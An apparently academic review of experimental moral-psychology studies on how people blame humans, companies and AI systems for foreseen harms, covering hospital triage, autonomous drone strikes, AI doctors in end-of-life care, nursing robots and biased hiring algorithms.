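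*In the loop, out of sync* also suggests that people can find the humans responsible for a faulty system. In its two experiments, 780 participants judged a case in which an AI wrongly gives a hospital patient low priority and the patient dies. Depending on the version, a nurse has to approve each decision, can step in when necessary, or has no part in the decision. Participants held the AI equally responsible in all three versions. Their ratings of the nurse depended heavily on whether the nurse had any part in the decision. It hardly mattered whether the nurse had to approve decisions or could step in, although regulators and scholars treat that distinction as important.

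The second experiment varied whether the system responded to the reasons its users cared about, and whether at least one person understood its abilities and limits. When neither condition was met, people put more blame on the IT staff who had designed the system and the board that had commissioned it, but their views of the nurse and the AI did not change. The death resulted from the AI's mistake, so it was not a foreseen side effect. People might judge the board differently if the system had predicted the death and the board had accepted that risk.

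Blame may depend as much on what the humans knew about the AI's forecast as on the forecast itself, but these experiments hardly examine this. Carro and Lagnado come closest, with a comparison of two developers. One skipped the security tests, while the other ran them, learned that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway. People blamed the two about equally. The user's instruction also differed between the stories, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the public would not excuse a company for being unaware of a danger it failed to test for. The legal test of virtual certainty is more lenient, because it depends on what the defendant actually foresaw.

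## Warfare: civilians at risk in a strike

The proportionality rule, a treaty rule for armed forces, deals specifically with foreseen side effects. It prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule is in article 51 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, and Crimes of War's *Art 51* reproduces the article in full. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, in a study of customary law for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), conclude that the rule also binds armies by custom, in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

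### Proportionality and double effect

The law of war and the doctrine of double effect have a similar structure. Article 51 forbids making civilians the object of an attack, as well as violence whose main purpose is to spread terror among them, so the terror bomber breaks the law however great the military gain. According to an expert report by the ICRC, the tactical bomber may go ahead only if he has taken all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce the civilian harm and does not expect that harm to be excessive. Within double effect, the first condition resembles Walzer's demand that the agent try to keep the harm small, and the second resembles the requirement of a proportionate reason.

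Double effect requires a good serious enough to justify the harm, whereas the law compares the harm with a military advantage. The law applies whether or not the war is just, so a soldier fighting for an aggressor can comply with it. In the fumes example, the ten people in the shelter would affect the legal calculation only to the extent that protecting them from the rocket launcher counts as a military advantage.

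The proportionality rule also covers only harm to civilians. Combatants are lawful targets, according to the ICRC's casebook, and an attacker may kill them on purpose. Knobe's lieutenant doesn't break the rule, because the dead are his own soldiers.

This rule suits machines that make numerical forecasts better than the English law of murder does, because it covers any harm that "may be expected", even if it is not virtually certain.

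The word "excessive" is harder to program because the law doesn't set how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. Wright, who attended a course for US Army lawyers in 2007, asked a panel of three experts whether there was any consensus on what the word means. Their answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was simply unreasonable. Anyone who builds a system to make this judgment has to choose among standards that experts disagree about.

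Criminal liability requires more than a breach of the rule. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to launch an attack "in the knowledge" that it will cause "clearly excessive" civilian harm, as an article in the legal journal *Justice* explains. A commander can therefore commit a war crime by causing civilian deaths as a side effect, without wanting or needing them.

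Ordinary people seem to care about both sides of the legal comparison. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, asked 1,046 American adults about military strikes whose features varied at random. Expected civilian casualties had the largest influence on support, and the strike's effectiveness also mattered. People also had strong preferences among weapons. They liked cyber attacks best, then conventional strikes, then cluster munitions, followed by chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They often preferred a strike with a weapon they found acceptable to a less deadly strike with one they disliked. The study didn't describe any of these weapons as autonomous, but if people dislike autonomous weapons too, they may oppose an autonomous strike even when it would kill fewer civilians.

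Based on five studies, Danielson et al. (2024) argue that people tend to assume unknown bystanders in a combat zone are enemies and therefore worry less about collateral damage.

### A child in the blast zone

In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz removed any such doubt by making the victim a child. In their story, based on the 2016 film *Eye in the Sky*, military and legal commanders have approved a missile strike to kill terrorists who are planning a suicide bombing, but the blast would endanger a child. The agent is a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI with no body. The agent either launches the strike or cancels it and risks the terrorist attack.

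The child's death would be a side effect, because the missile would still kill the terrorists if the child were elsewhere. But the story presents the death as a risk, so it may be closer to a known risk than to a harm the agent fully expects. Because the legal commanders have already approved the strike, participants don't have to decide whether the risk to the child is excessive.

In the first study, 720 participants each read one version, said whether the decision was morally wrong, and rated the agent's blame from 0 to 100. The table shows how many called the decision wrong.

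| Decision | Human pilot | Drone or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Launches the strike | 15% | 28% |
| Cancels the strike | 26% | 20% |

Most people accepted either decision, but the pattern of acceptance differed between the pilot and the machines (p = 0.02). Blame followed a similar pattern. People blamed the pilot slightly more than the machines for cancelling (0.28 standard deviations) and slightly less for launching (0.16). They blamed the pilot more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed the machines about equally for either. The gap between the two decisions was about 14 points wider for the pilot. Judgments of the drone and the AI did not differ significantly.

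One possible explanation for the difference in blame is that people think a human has a stronger duty than a machine to stop the terrorists. Malle and colleagues tested this in two further studies by asking what the agent should do before revealing what it did. They found that 83% thought the pilot should launch the strike, 83% thought the AI should and 80% thought the drone should, so people saw the duty as the same. In the second study, which had 549 participants and compared only the pilot and the AI, the difference in blame appeared again and was slightly larger.

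### Orders as a justification

Malle and colleagues think people allow the pilot a justification they don't allow the machines. The pilot's commanders approved the strike, so launching follows their decision and cancelling goes against it. The commanders approved the machine's strike too, but people may not readily think of a machine as a subordinate. If so, the commanders' approval does less to excuse the machine for launching, and cancelling looks less like disobedience.

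This account would also explain why the results differ from those of the mine-train experiments. In those experiments, people tended to blame a robot more than a human for doing nothing, but in the strike story they blamed the human more for holding back. Sympathy with a person's reluctance to kill can't explain both results, since it should have reduced blame for the human pilot who spared the child. The pilot, unlike the repairman, has a reason to act that his superiors have endorsed.

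The third study, with 556 participants, tested the account by changing how independent each agent seemed. The researchers removed the word "autonomous" from all but the first mention of the drone, to make it seem more like part of the command structure. The difference in blame between drone and pilot was then not statistically significant (p = 0.24). They also wrote a version in which the pilot checks in with his commanders and receives full authority to decide, so he would not be disobeying anyone by cancelling. People blamed the ordinary pilot over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching, but the gap was 8.5 points for the pilot with full authority.

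These tests offer only modest support. The change for the authorised pilot was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the drone result rests on comparing a significant difference in one study with a non-significant one in another. Another explanation is that, without the word "autonomous", participants may have pictured the familiar kind of drone, flown remotely by a human, and so have judged a human in both cases. Commanders who leave the decision to the pilot may also seem to be telling him that either choice is acceptable.

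Malle and colleagues suggest that designers who want people to judge machines as they judge humans must explicitly place the machines within a structure of social relations and norms. Scheutz and Malle add that machines may have to state their justifications, because people can't imagine how a machine experiences a decision. A targeting system could do both by announcing that its commanders had approved the strike. But the announcement could also reduce blame for a strike that the commanders should never have approved.

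### People who refuse to judge a machine

Many participants rejected the premise of the first study. Malle and colleagues searched people's written explanations for phrases such as "it's a machine" and "merely programmed", and concluded that 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone had denied that it could be a moral agent. They excluded these people, which left about 500 participants.

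The researchers argue that the exclusions could not have created the difference between human and machine, because most of the excluded participants gave the machines little or no blame for anything. Including them would have lowered the machines' average blame for both cancelling and launching, without creating a difference between the two. This is a reasonable defence of the finding that the decision affected the pilot's blame more than the machines'.

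The finding that people blame the pilot less than the machines for launching the strike is less secure, since that difference was the smaller of the two. If half the people who judged the drone had given it no blame, its average would have been about half as high, and probably lower than the pilot's. Among the public as a whole, the pilot may well receive more blame than the drone whichever decision he makes.

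The exclusions also made the groups less comparable, even though participants had been randomly assigned. The machine groups now contained only people willing to treat a machine as a moral agent, while the pilot's group still included people who would have refused. If the two kinds of people also differ in how much they respect military orders, that could explain some of the difference in blame. Researchers could avoid the problem by asking everyone, before the story, whether a machine can be a moral agent.

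*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) treats such refusals as a normal part of moral judgment. When an algorithm causes harm, people first decide whether it makes sense to blame the machine. Some accept the idea and blame machines as much as humans, while others see AI systems as subordinates of their developers and users and blame them moderately. This complicates the chain-of-command explanation, because someone who sees the drone as a subordinate might well call it "merely programmed", and Malle and colleagues would then have excluded that person. The remaining participants may have seen machines as independent partly because the researchers had removed those who did not.

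The same work found that blame for humans, but not for machines, depended on how unfair and harmful the decision was. Likewise, people who read the strike story blamed the machines about equally for launching and for cancelling the strike. Perhaps people pay less attention to the decision when they blame a machine. If so, orders may explain little of this pattern.

### A war crime by a human or a machine

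In Kneer and Christen's experiment, 307 participants from the US, Japan and Germany read about a General Smith who sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. Without orders to do so, the pilot drops a bomb on a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. In one version the pilot is an experienced human named Woods, and in the other it is EMEX2, an AI system that can make its own decisions.

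The story comes from a thought experiment by Sparrow, in which the machine bombs the soldiers deliberately and with full knowledge of the situation, perhaps to avoid having to guard prisoners or to frighten other troops. The deaths are therefore not a side effect of the machine's action, and the victims are not civilians. The general sent the aircraft to attack a factory and did not aim at the soldiers' deaths, and nothing in the outline of the story suggests that he expected them.

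People judged the bombing about equally wrong whether Woods or EMEX2 carried it out, but they divided responsibility differently. The table gives the differences in moral responsibility in standard deviations.

| Country | How much less responsible the AI pilot was than the human pilot | How much more responsible the general was for sending the AI |
|---|---|---|
| US | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 0.80 | 0.70 |
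| Germany | 1.22 | 0.73 |

The difference between the pilots looks much larger in Germany than in the US, but the variation between countries was not significant (p = 0.088). On average, participants in the US and Germany rated the AI pilot's responsibility above the midpoint of the scale, and those in Japan rated it close to the midpoint. Americans and Germans clearly held the general responsible only if he had sent the AI, while Japanese participants held him responsible in both versions.

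Kneer and Christen warn that people partly excuse commanders who work with an autonomous system. But in their figures, people held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending Woods, the human pilot. The warning makes more sense if one compares the general with Woods. People held the general who sent the AI less responsible than they held Woods for dropping the bomb, so replacing Woods with a machine leaves no human who is held as responsible as he was.

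Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of the US public. When a mistake led to civilian deaths, people blamed the drone operator less the more autonomous the machine was. This can be reconciled with the previous finding if people assign blame according to control over the decision. An operator has less control over a more autonomous machine, but a general still chooses whether to send it. Neither study measured blame for both an operator and a commander, so some of the operator's blame may disappear rather than shift to the commander.

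### Mistakes and expected deaths

The civilian deaths in Zwald and colleagues' study resulted from mistakes, and recent research on support for autonomous weapons also focuses on them. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the US, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what people read about targeting risks, such as misidentification, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk affected support similarly in all four countries, but the identity of the enemy made no significant difference. Support was highest in China.

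Misidentification is a different problem from a foreseen side effect. A system that mistakes a civilian for a fighter targets that person in error. Better recognition would prevent such deaths, but not the deaths of civilians whom the system correctly identified, expected to kill and judged an acceptable loss.

Some people would reject that judgment whatever the numbers, because a machine made it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey, measures this attitude by asking whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, and whether autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable. The questions deliberately leave out civilian protection and compliance with the law, so the answers can't show how many of these people would change their minds if an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians.

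Other evidence suggests that opposition to autonomous weapons often depends on the circumstances. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2015 US experiment in which 61% supported these weapons when they were presented as protecting American soldiers and as more effective than the alternatives. Support was 41% when they were presented as offensive and no more effective. In another 2015 survey, 71% preferred their country to use remotely operated weapons over autonomous ones. But a 2024 study in Japan found no significant preference between the two, although participants cared more about avoiding civilian casualties than military ones.

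### The death toll and intentionality

When a strike kills many civilians, people may conclude that the attacker killed them intentionally, and their opinion of the war may influence that judgment. Jones (2009), in *The good, the bad and the intentional*, gives the example of George Bush and Tony Blair, who surely knew that invading Iraq would kill civilians. Jones suggests that whether people say the two leaders caused those deaths intentionally will probably depend on whether they think the war was right.

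Oda (2023) varied the number of deaths in Knobe's lieutenant story. The squad now has ten members, and none, five or all ten of them die after the sergeant's warning. In a further version, the order takes the squad out of danger and nobody dies. The 258 Japanese adults in the analysis rated intentionality, and blame or praise, from 0 to 8.

| Version | Median intentionality | Median blame |
|---|---|---|
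| Out of danger, nobody dies | 5 | (praise, not blame) |
| Into danger, nobody dies | 7 | 6 |
| Into danger, five die | 8 | 7 |
| Into danger, ten die | 8 | 7 |

Intentionality ratings did not differ significantly between the three versions in which the squad moves into danger. Blame was higher when soldiers died than when none did, but no higher for ten deaths than for five. In the two versions where all ten soldiers survived, people gave clearly higher intentionality ratings when the lieutenant had knowingly put the squad in danger. Oda concludes that people respond to what the lieutenant knew beforehand, not to the outcome.

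The ratings had little room to rise, however, because 48% of participants chose the highest possible score for intentionality even when nobody died. The French judges' ratings of the beach-town mayor had more room to rise, and they did rise with severity. The number of deaths would also have been irrelevant if participants were judging the exposure to enemy fire, as Knobe's participants were.

Oda's result seems to conflict with a 2023 study by Traven and others, cited by Allison and colleagues, which found that Americans are likely to believe that high levels of collateral damage were intentional. The results may differ because Oda told readers exactly what the lieutenant expected. After a real strike, the public seldom knows what the attacker expected and may try to infer it from the number of dead. An autonomous targeting system could record how many deaths it expected, and if the army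 published that record, people could judge the strike by the forecast.

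## Medicine: treatment that is expected to harm

A patient harmed by a treatment has usually agreed to it and stood to benefit from it, unlike a civilian killed in an air strike or a neighbour whose water a farm pollutes. Doctors therefore had ways of handling foreseen harm long before anyone considered giving such decisions to machines.

### Pain relief that may shorten life

The standard example is a doctor giving morphine to a dying patient in severe pain. Morphine can slow breathing, so a large dose might bring death sooner. The doctrine of double effect allows the dose if the doctor aims only to relieve the pain and the suffering is bad enough to justify the risk.

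In practice, proportion mostly depends on dosage. *British laypeople's attitudes towards gradual sedation, sedation to unconsciousness and euthanasia* (Takla, Savulescu and colleagues, 2021) reports that, under British guidance, doctors should start with the lowest effective dose of a sedative and increase it as the symptoms require. The patient may end up unconscious, but the doctor should not aim directly at unconsciousness. A dose that would be unacceptable as the first injection can therefore be acceptable if the doctor reached it in steps.

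Consent determines who makes the trade-off. In a case from *A conscious choice*, a 75-year-old man with a week or two to live asks his doctors to make him as comfortable as possible, even if he loses consciousness. He bears that loss and has decided that the comfort is worth it. Kendal (2024), in *How the Doctrine of Double Effect Rhetoric Harms Patients*, goes further and objects to the doctrine's assumption that death is an evil for the patient, which someone asking for an assisted death would presumably reject.

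The example is less clear-cut in medicine than in philosophy. *Changes in attitudes towards hastened death among Finnish physicians* cites growing evidence that opioids do not shorten life when doctors adjust the dose to the symptoms, although high doses depress breathing. In many real cases, then, an earlier death is at most a known risk. Doctors' intentions are not always clear either. *Goods, causes and intentions* argues from interviews and surveys that many physicians who sedate dying patients have several intentions at once, which can partly include the patient's death.

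### Do the public and doctors accept the distinction?

Two surveys examined whether a doctor's purpose matters when the drugs are the same. In *Withholding and withdrawing life-sustaining treatment*, Rydvall and Lynöe (2008) surveyed 289 Swedish doctors and 501 members of the public about a dying woman who develops convulsions after doctors remove her ventilator. Takla and colleagues surveyed 509 people in the UK.

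| Respondents | Accept drugs given to relieve suffering | Accept drugs given to hasten death |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish doctors | 98% | 10% |
| Swedish public | 96% | 46% |
| British public | 88% | 40% |

Doctors make this distinction much more sharply than the public does. The Swedish figures are the better evidence, because the statement about relieving suffering specified that the drugs might hasten death. But 49% of the Swedish public also agreed that doctors should give the drugs only if this did not risk hastening death. Many people must have agreed with both statements, so their views may be less settled than they appear from the percentages.

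Only 40% of the British respondents thought it acceptable for a doctor to give painkillers with the intention of hastening death, yet 76% thought it ethical to offer a dying patient euthanasia. Consent may explain the difference, because a patient can refuse an offer, whereas the painkiller question covered only the doctor's intention.

Rodríguez-Arias, Rodríguez-López and colleagues (2020), in *How Do People Use 'Killing', 'Letting Die' and Related Bioethical Concepts?*, tested whether a patient's consent affects how people describe the patient's death. Their 306 participants, of whom 184 were medical students or professionals, read about a doctor who withholds a ventilator, removes one or gives a lethal injection, with the patient either agreeing or objecting. When the patient agreed, participants tended to say that the illness caused the death and that the doctor let the patient die. When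 the patient objected, they tended to say that the doctor caused the death and killed the patient.

Consent therefore changes what people think the doctor did, as well as whether they approve of the harm. This matters for double effect, which depends on how the act is described. The experiment doesn't cover people who have neither agreed nor refused because nobody consulted them, such as the farm's neighbour.

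A doctor's motive also affects whether people judge a foreseen harm to be intentional. In *Experimental Philosophy, Clinical Intentions, and Evaluative Judgment*, Jansen, Fogel and Brubaker (2013) gave 143 physicians two stories modelled on Knobe's chairman. In one, a colleague warns Dr Smith that a high dose of pain medication could kill a badly burned patient. Dr Smith gives the dose anyway and says he doesn't care whether the patient lives or dies. In the other, Dr Green enrols cancer patients in risky research to save his practice from bankruptcy and says he doesn't care whether it harms them. Of the physicians who read about the harms, 15% said that Dr Smith had intentionally caused the death, while 69% said that Dr Green had intentionally harmed his patients.

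In the versions with good side effects, 36% said that Dr Smith had intentionally helped his patient recover, and 11% said that Dr Green had intentionally benefited his. The usual side-effect effect appeared for Dr Green but reversed for Dr Smith. Both are doctors who declare their indifference, so neither the profession nor the indifference can explain the contrast. Dr Green's profit motive is an obvious possible explanation, but he also harms several people instead of one, and some physicians may have thought that death was a mercy for the burned man. Comparisons between domains therefore need care, because a doctor who acts for profit may seem more like Knobe's chairman than like other doctors.

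### When a machine turns off life support

*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants in total. Most used a story set in 2051 about Andy, who has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. A human or robot doctor concludes that he will probably never wake up, and either turns off his life support or keeps it on. Participants rated their moral approval of the decision from 1 to 7.

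Among 628 English speakers, approval for turning off life support was 0.76 points higher when the doctor was human than when it was an AI. A Czech version with 301 participants found a gap of 0.52 points. Neither sample showed a significant gap when the doctor kept the patient alive. The asymmetry in the paper's title is this difference between the two decisions.

People approved less when an AI was involved, even if a human had the final say. In two further experiments, one doctor recommended turning off the life support and another made the decision. Approval was higher when both doctors were human than when at least one was an AI. The difference was 0.57 points among 285 Finnish speakers and 0.77 among 401 English speakers. Another experiment, with 1,154 people, found the lowest approval when both were AIs, and again found no such pattern when the decision was to keep Andy alive.

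Turning off Andy's life support is a decision to let him die, so his death is not a clear example of a side effect. The fourth study is more relevant. Its 830 participants read about a conscious, terminally ill man who cannot breathe properly and repeatedly tells his doctor that he does not want to suffer any more. Depending on the version, the human or robot doctor never starts the ventilator, removes it, gives pain relief that unintentionally kills him, or sedates him deeply so that he dies.

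Overall, people approved of the human doctor's decision more than the machine's, by 0.43 points. The gap was significant for the pain relief with the fatal side effect, so people judge a machine more harshly than a doctor for such a death even when the patient has asked for help. Removing the ventilator was the only treatment without a significant gap (0.29 points, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.70). According to the abstract, the gap also disappeared for lethal injection, but the detailed results show a significant gap for the fatal sedation. Even the ventilator exception is doubtful, because the first analysis found no significant evidence that the gap depended on the treatment.

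This experiment offers only weak evidence that people distinguish intended deaths from side effects. Participants approved slightly more of withholding the ventilator and of the risky pain relief than of the other two treatments. This difference became significant only after the researchers dropped one of their six approval questions because the answers to it followed an odd pattern. The researchers also treat all eight experiments as exploratory.

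Doubts about machines' competence may explain part of the preference for human doctors. When Laakasuo and colleagues told people that both the human and the robot doctor were highly competent, approval for turning off a patient's life support was almost the same for both. In their last experiment, which had 1,097 participants and only AI doctors, approval was slightly higher when the AI was more accurate or could explain how it reached its decision.

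A reviewer of the paper suggested that competence might matter because turning off life support by mistake kills someone who could have recovered, while keeping it on leaves time to correct a mistake. If people trust a robot's prognosis less, they should therefore want it to keep life support on. This fits the first experiments well, but it doesn't explain a new gap that appeared when the doctors were competent. People then approved of the human 0.47 points more than the robot for keeping Andy alive.

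### Robots that override a refusal

In the euthanasia stories, patients either asked for help or could not say what they wanted. Several of the same researchers had already studied patients who refuse treatment. In Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues' *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023), a doctor orders a human or robot nurse to make sure a patient takes a medicine that would help but is not strictly necessary. The patient refuses, and the nurse either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the doctor.

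The team first read the story about the robot to 30 Finnish care home residents, whose average age was 80. Two-thirds held the doctor or the robot's programmer responsible for the forced medication, and many were adamant that the robot was not responsible. Some thought it would be even worse if a human nurse did it, because a human would know what they were doing. Others preferred a human nurse because they could at least ask a human for an explanation.

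In the first of four follow-up experiments, 135 visitors to a public library rated forced medication 0.97 points lower on a 7-point scale when the nurse was a robot rather than a human. They rated the two about equally for respecting the patient's refusal. The other three also found lower ratings for the robot that used force, and each tested a possible explanation.

- Competence: among 981 people, the gap was 0.58 points when the story described the nurse as highly competent and 0.68 when it described the nurse as incompetent.
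- A bad outcome: among 267 people, the gap was 0.56 points if the patient was still alive the next day and 0.70 if the patient had died of a sudden illness.
- The chain of command: among 500 people, the gap was about the same whether the order came from a human doctor or an AI.

The second of these results also bears on Stuart and Kneer's inverse outcome effect, in which people blamed a robot less after a harm. In the nursing study, approval of the robot that had used force fell by 0.60 points when the patient died. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because one concerns approval and the other blame, but the nursing result gives no sign that people judge a machine less harshly after a death.

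In the nursing story, the nurse neither intended nor foresaw the death. The foreseen harm was violating the patient's wishes by forcing the medicine on them, but that was the nurse's means of getting them to take it, not a side effect.

### Consent, role or dislike of machines?

The table compares the two sets of experiments by what the patient wanted.

| Decision | Patient's wishes | How much more people approved of the human |
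|---|---|---|
| Forces medication | Refuses it | 0.56 to 0.97 points in three experiments |
| Leaves patient unmedicated | Refuses medication | Little or no difference |
| Turns off life support | Unknown | 0.52 and 0.76 points |
| Keeps life support on | Unknown | No significant difference, except between highly competent doctors |
| Gives pain relief that kills as a side effect | Asks for an end to suffering | Significant, at least 0.44 points |
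| Removes ventilator | Asks for an end to suffering | 0.29 points, not significant |

Consent accounts for some of this pattern. People object most consistently to the machine when it overrides a refusal or ends the life of somebody who cannot speak. However, even when the patient asked for help, people did not judge the robot doctor as favorably as the human one. One reason may be that the patient in the story asked for relief but was not said to have agreed to let a machine choose the treatment. Comparing the sizes of the gaps is also risky, because the two projects used different acts and approval questions. Repeating Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues' experiment with a robot doctor would avoid this problem, since they kept the act the same and changed only the patient's wishes.

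Professional role is a weaker explanation. If people trusted doctors and nurses because of their position, they should also prefer them to machines when the decision is to keep a patient alive or respect a refusal, and mostly they don't. A narrower explanation, similar to Malle and colleagues' account of the drone strike, is that the doctor's order excuses a human nurse but not a robot. But the gap was just as large when an AI gave the order, and it also appeared in Andy's story when nobody had given one. These experiments cannot rule out role altogether, because every human in them was a professional. A comparison with a relative who makes the same decision would help to separate the effect of being a doctor from the effect of being human.

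A general dislike of machines deciding about life and death cannot be the whole explanation either, because keeping Andy on life support is also a decision about his life. That dislike does fit the fourth euthanasia study, where people approved less of the robot even when it withheld the ventilator. The evidence best supports a mild preference for human doctors combined with a stronger objection when a machine takes away something the patient has not clearly given up.

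### Mistakes and accepted harms

Experiments on blame for a medical AI that knowingly accepts a side effect seem to be rare. The closest is the experiment that used the story about fatal pain relief, but it measured approval rather than blame. Studies of mistakes, such as *In the loop, out of sync*, where an AI wrongly gives a patient low priority, are a poor substitute because making a mistake is a different kind of fault from knowingly accepting harm.

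Suppose a dosing agent treats 1,000 patients with a blood thinner. Without the drug, 100 of them would die of clots. With it, 10 die of clots and 20 bleed to death, as the agent predicted. The agent accepted those 20 deaths to save 70 lives overall. If the agent misreads another patient's weight and gives a fatal overdose, that patient also bleeds to death, but this time the agent's forecast was wrong.

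As with air strikes, better prediction would prevent the mistake but not necessarily the deaths accepted as a side effect. Here, it would prevent those deaths only if it showed which patients were going to bleed. So the finding that people approve more of accurate machines may not apply to the foreseen side effects of a machine's decisions. Consent also differs, because patients can agree to a 2% risk of fatal bleeding but have not agreed to an overdose.

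Different people may also deserve blame. If the harm was a mistake, one would ask who built and tested the system, but if it was accepted, it matters more who decided how many deaths from bleeding to allow in order to prevent the clots, and whether anyone told the patients.

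## Business and policing: pollution, discrimination and wrongful suspicion

Foreseen harm in business typically falls on outsiders while the business keeps the gain. A farm that pollutes a river, for example, profits from its crop while harming people downstream who have no stake in the farm and never agreed to the pollution. Profit is seldom a good enough reason for injuring people, so many business cases fail double effect's requirement of a proportionate good, as Foot's merchants did when they sold poisonous oil. But governments permit some pollution, so a company that keeps within its permit can cause harm it foresees without breaking any rule.

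In these cases, people are often judging a company, and a company can do things that nobody in it wants. When people say that a company polluted a river intentionally, it isn't obvious whose state of mind they are judging. The same question arises when an AI agent manages a business, because the company gives the agent its objective, but perhaps nobody there made its particular decisions.

### The side-effect effect for companies

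Michael and Szigeti (2019), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, replaced Knobe's chairman with a group. In their first version, a board approves the profitable programme and says it doesn't care at all about harming (or helping) the environment. Participants rated from 0 to 8 how much they agreed that the board had brought about the side effect intentionally. The table shows the share who answered 5 or more.

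| Agent | Participants | States its indifference? | Harm was intentional | Help was intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 65 | Yes | 97% | 21% |
| Board whose members all opposed the programme | 102 | No | 76% | 23% |
| Company, "ACME Inc." | 206 | No | 87% | 44% |

The effect appeared in every version, and judgments of blame and praise followed the same pattern. For ACME, 91% thought the company deserved blame for the harm, while 44% thought it deserved praise for the help.

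In another experiment, with 411 participants, the board had three named members who personally supported or opposed the programme but had to follow the board's usual procedure. Participants gave the members less blame or praise if they had opposed the programme, with an average of 5.2 compared with 5.9 if they had supported it. The board's average was 6.2 in both cases. Michael and Szigeti conclude that people attribute intentions and blame to the group itself, and do not simply add up their judgments of its members. Participants still held the dissenting members partly to blame, so the two judgments are not entirely separate.

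In the robot experiments, the side-effect effect may have reversed in O'Reilly and colleagues' reworded stories because readers no longer realised that the agent expected the side effect. The ACME story includes an explicit forecast and nobody in it expresses indifference, yet the effect doesn't reverse, which makes it more likely that the missing forecast contributed to the reversal. This isn't a clean test, though, because ACME is a company and is described as acting to maximise profits, so readers could infer that it didn't care about the side effect.

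ACME and the board that declared its indifference differ most in the answers about help, where the share was 21% for the board and 44% for ACME. Perhaps saying "we don't care" mainly reduces the credit an agent gets for a good side effect, and adds little to the blame for a bad one. This is only a guess, because the type of agent changed along with the wording.

### Is an AI manager more like a person or a firm?

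People judge companies and individual people fairly similarly. In the fertiliser study, they blamed the company and the employee about equally, and the robot less. The side-effect effect also appears in judgments of companies, but Kegel and Ghanem did not find it for a humanoid robot. This evidence suggests that people judge an obviously mechanical manager differently from both a human manager and a company.

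Part of the reason may be that people readily believe a manager wants a bonus or a firm wants profit, but are less ready to believe that a machine wants anything for itself. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) report five studies in which people rated AI above humans in the job of upholding moral rules that others had set, a preference they attribute to people seeing no ulterior motives in the AI. An AI farm manager that maximises profit has a different job, and people might well see the firm's motive in its objective.

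*Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, by Eng and Yam, reports that people punish machines for wrongdoing but get less of a sense of justice from it than from punishing a human. Fining the company might satisfy them more, but testing this properly would require an experiment in which a human manager, an AI manager and a company each receive the same forecast and cause the same pollution.

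### Why a biased algorithm causes less outrage

Discrimination in hiring also harms people outside the business. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, bases its main story on a recruitment algorithm that Amazon developed and then scrapped. In the story, an audit finds that a technology company hires almost no women as software engineers because the screener, either a human resources (HR) specialist or a self-learning algorithm, systematically gives women's applications fewer stars than men's. In the paper's second study, 770 people rated the following from 0 to 100.

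| Rating | Algorithm | HR specialist | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener was motivated by prejudice | 59 | 75 | 0.58 |
| Screener intended not to hire women | 54 | 75 | 0.69 |
| Participant's own outrage | 61 | 73 | 0.42 |

Bigman and colleagues attribute the lower outrage at the algorithm to participants seeing it as less prejudiced than the human screener. Once the researchers accounted for perceived prejudice, they found no remaining difference in outrage between the two.

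In one experiment, they also varied the perceived prejudice directly by telling some participants that the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, and others that it came from a company run by women that paid both sexes equally. Outrage averaged 5.8 on a 7-point scale for the first algorithm and 5.0 for the second. The sexist company's algorithm caused as much outrage as a human did. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have been angry at the programmers rather than the program.

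Another experiment fits the explanation less well. When the story described the algorithm as forming tastes and opinions like a human, perceived prejudice rose from 46 to 60 out of 100, but outrage stayed at 52. The researchers suggest that a human-like description also makes people more forgiving, which would cancel out the extra outrage.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the second study, the difference in outrage was not significant among the first 240 people (p = 0.098), so the team recruited more, and it did the same in the experiment about the programmers. Adding participants after a nonsignificant result makes a false positive more likely, even though the team registered each addition in advance. But five further experiments all found less outrage at the algorithm, with differences between 0.26 and 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest difference came from the largest sample,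 about 1,500 people in the UK, so the true effect may be modest.

Later work by other teams mostly agrees. The title of Xu, Yu and Peng (2022), *Algorithmic discrimination causes less desire for moral punishment than human discrimination*, gives the finding, which their preprint reports in all six experiments. In *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared responses to AI and human discrimination based on education, age and gender. Average moral responses were 0.8 to 0.9 points lower for the AI, or roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. The gap was wider for people's emotions and intended actions than for their moral assessment of the discrimination.

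*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, reports the one contrary result. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. The abstract doesn't explain why the results differ from the earlier ones.

None of this is direct evidence about foreseen side effects, because in the main story an audit uncovers the discrimination and nothing suggests that the company or the algorithm expected it. If the company kept using the algorithm after the audit, the discrimination would be foreseen, and people might judge the company much more harshly.

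Whether discrimination by an algorithm is a side effect depends on how the algorithm works. Suppose an algorithm predicts which employees will stay longest. If it gives women lower scores because women have left more often in the past, it is using their sex to make the prediction, so the lower scores are closer to a means. If it gives higher scores for unbroken employment, which fewer women have, women's lower scores are a side effect.

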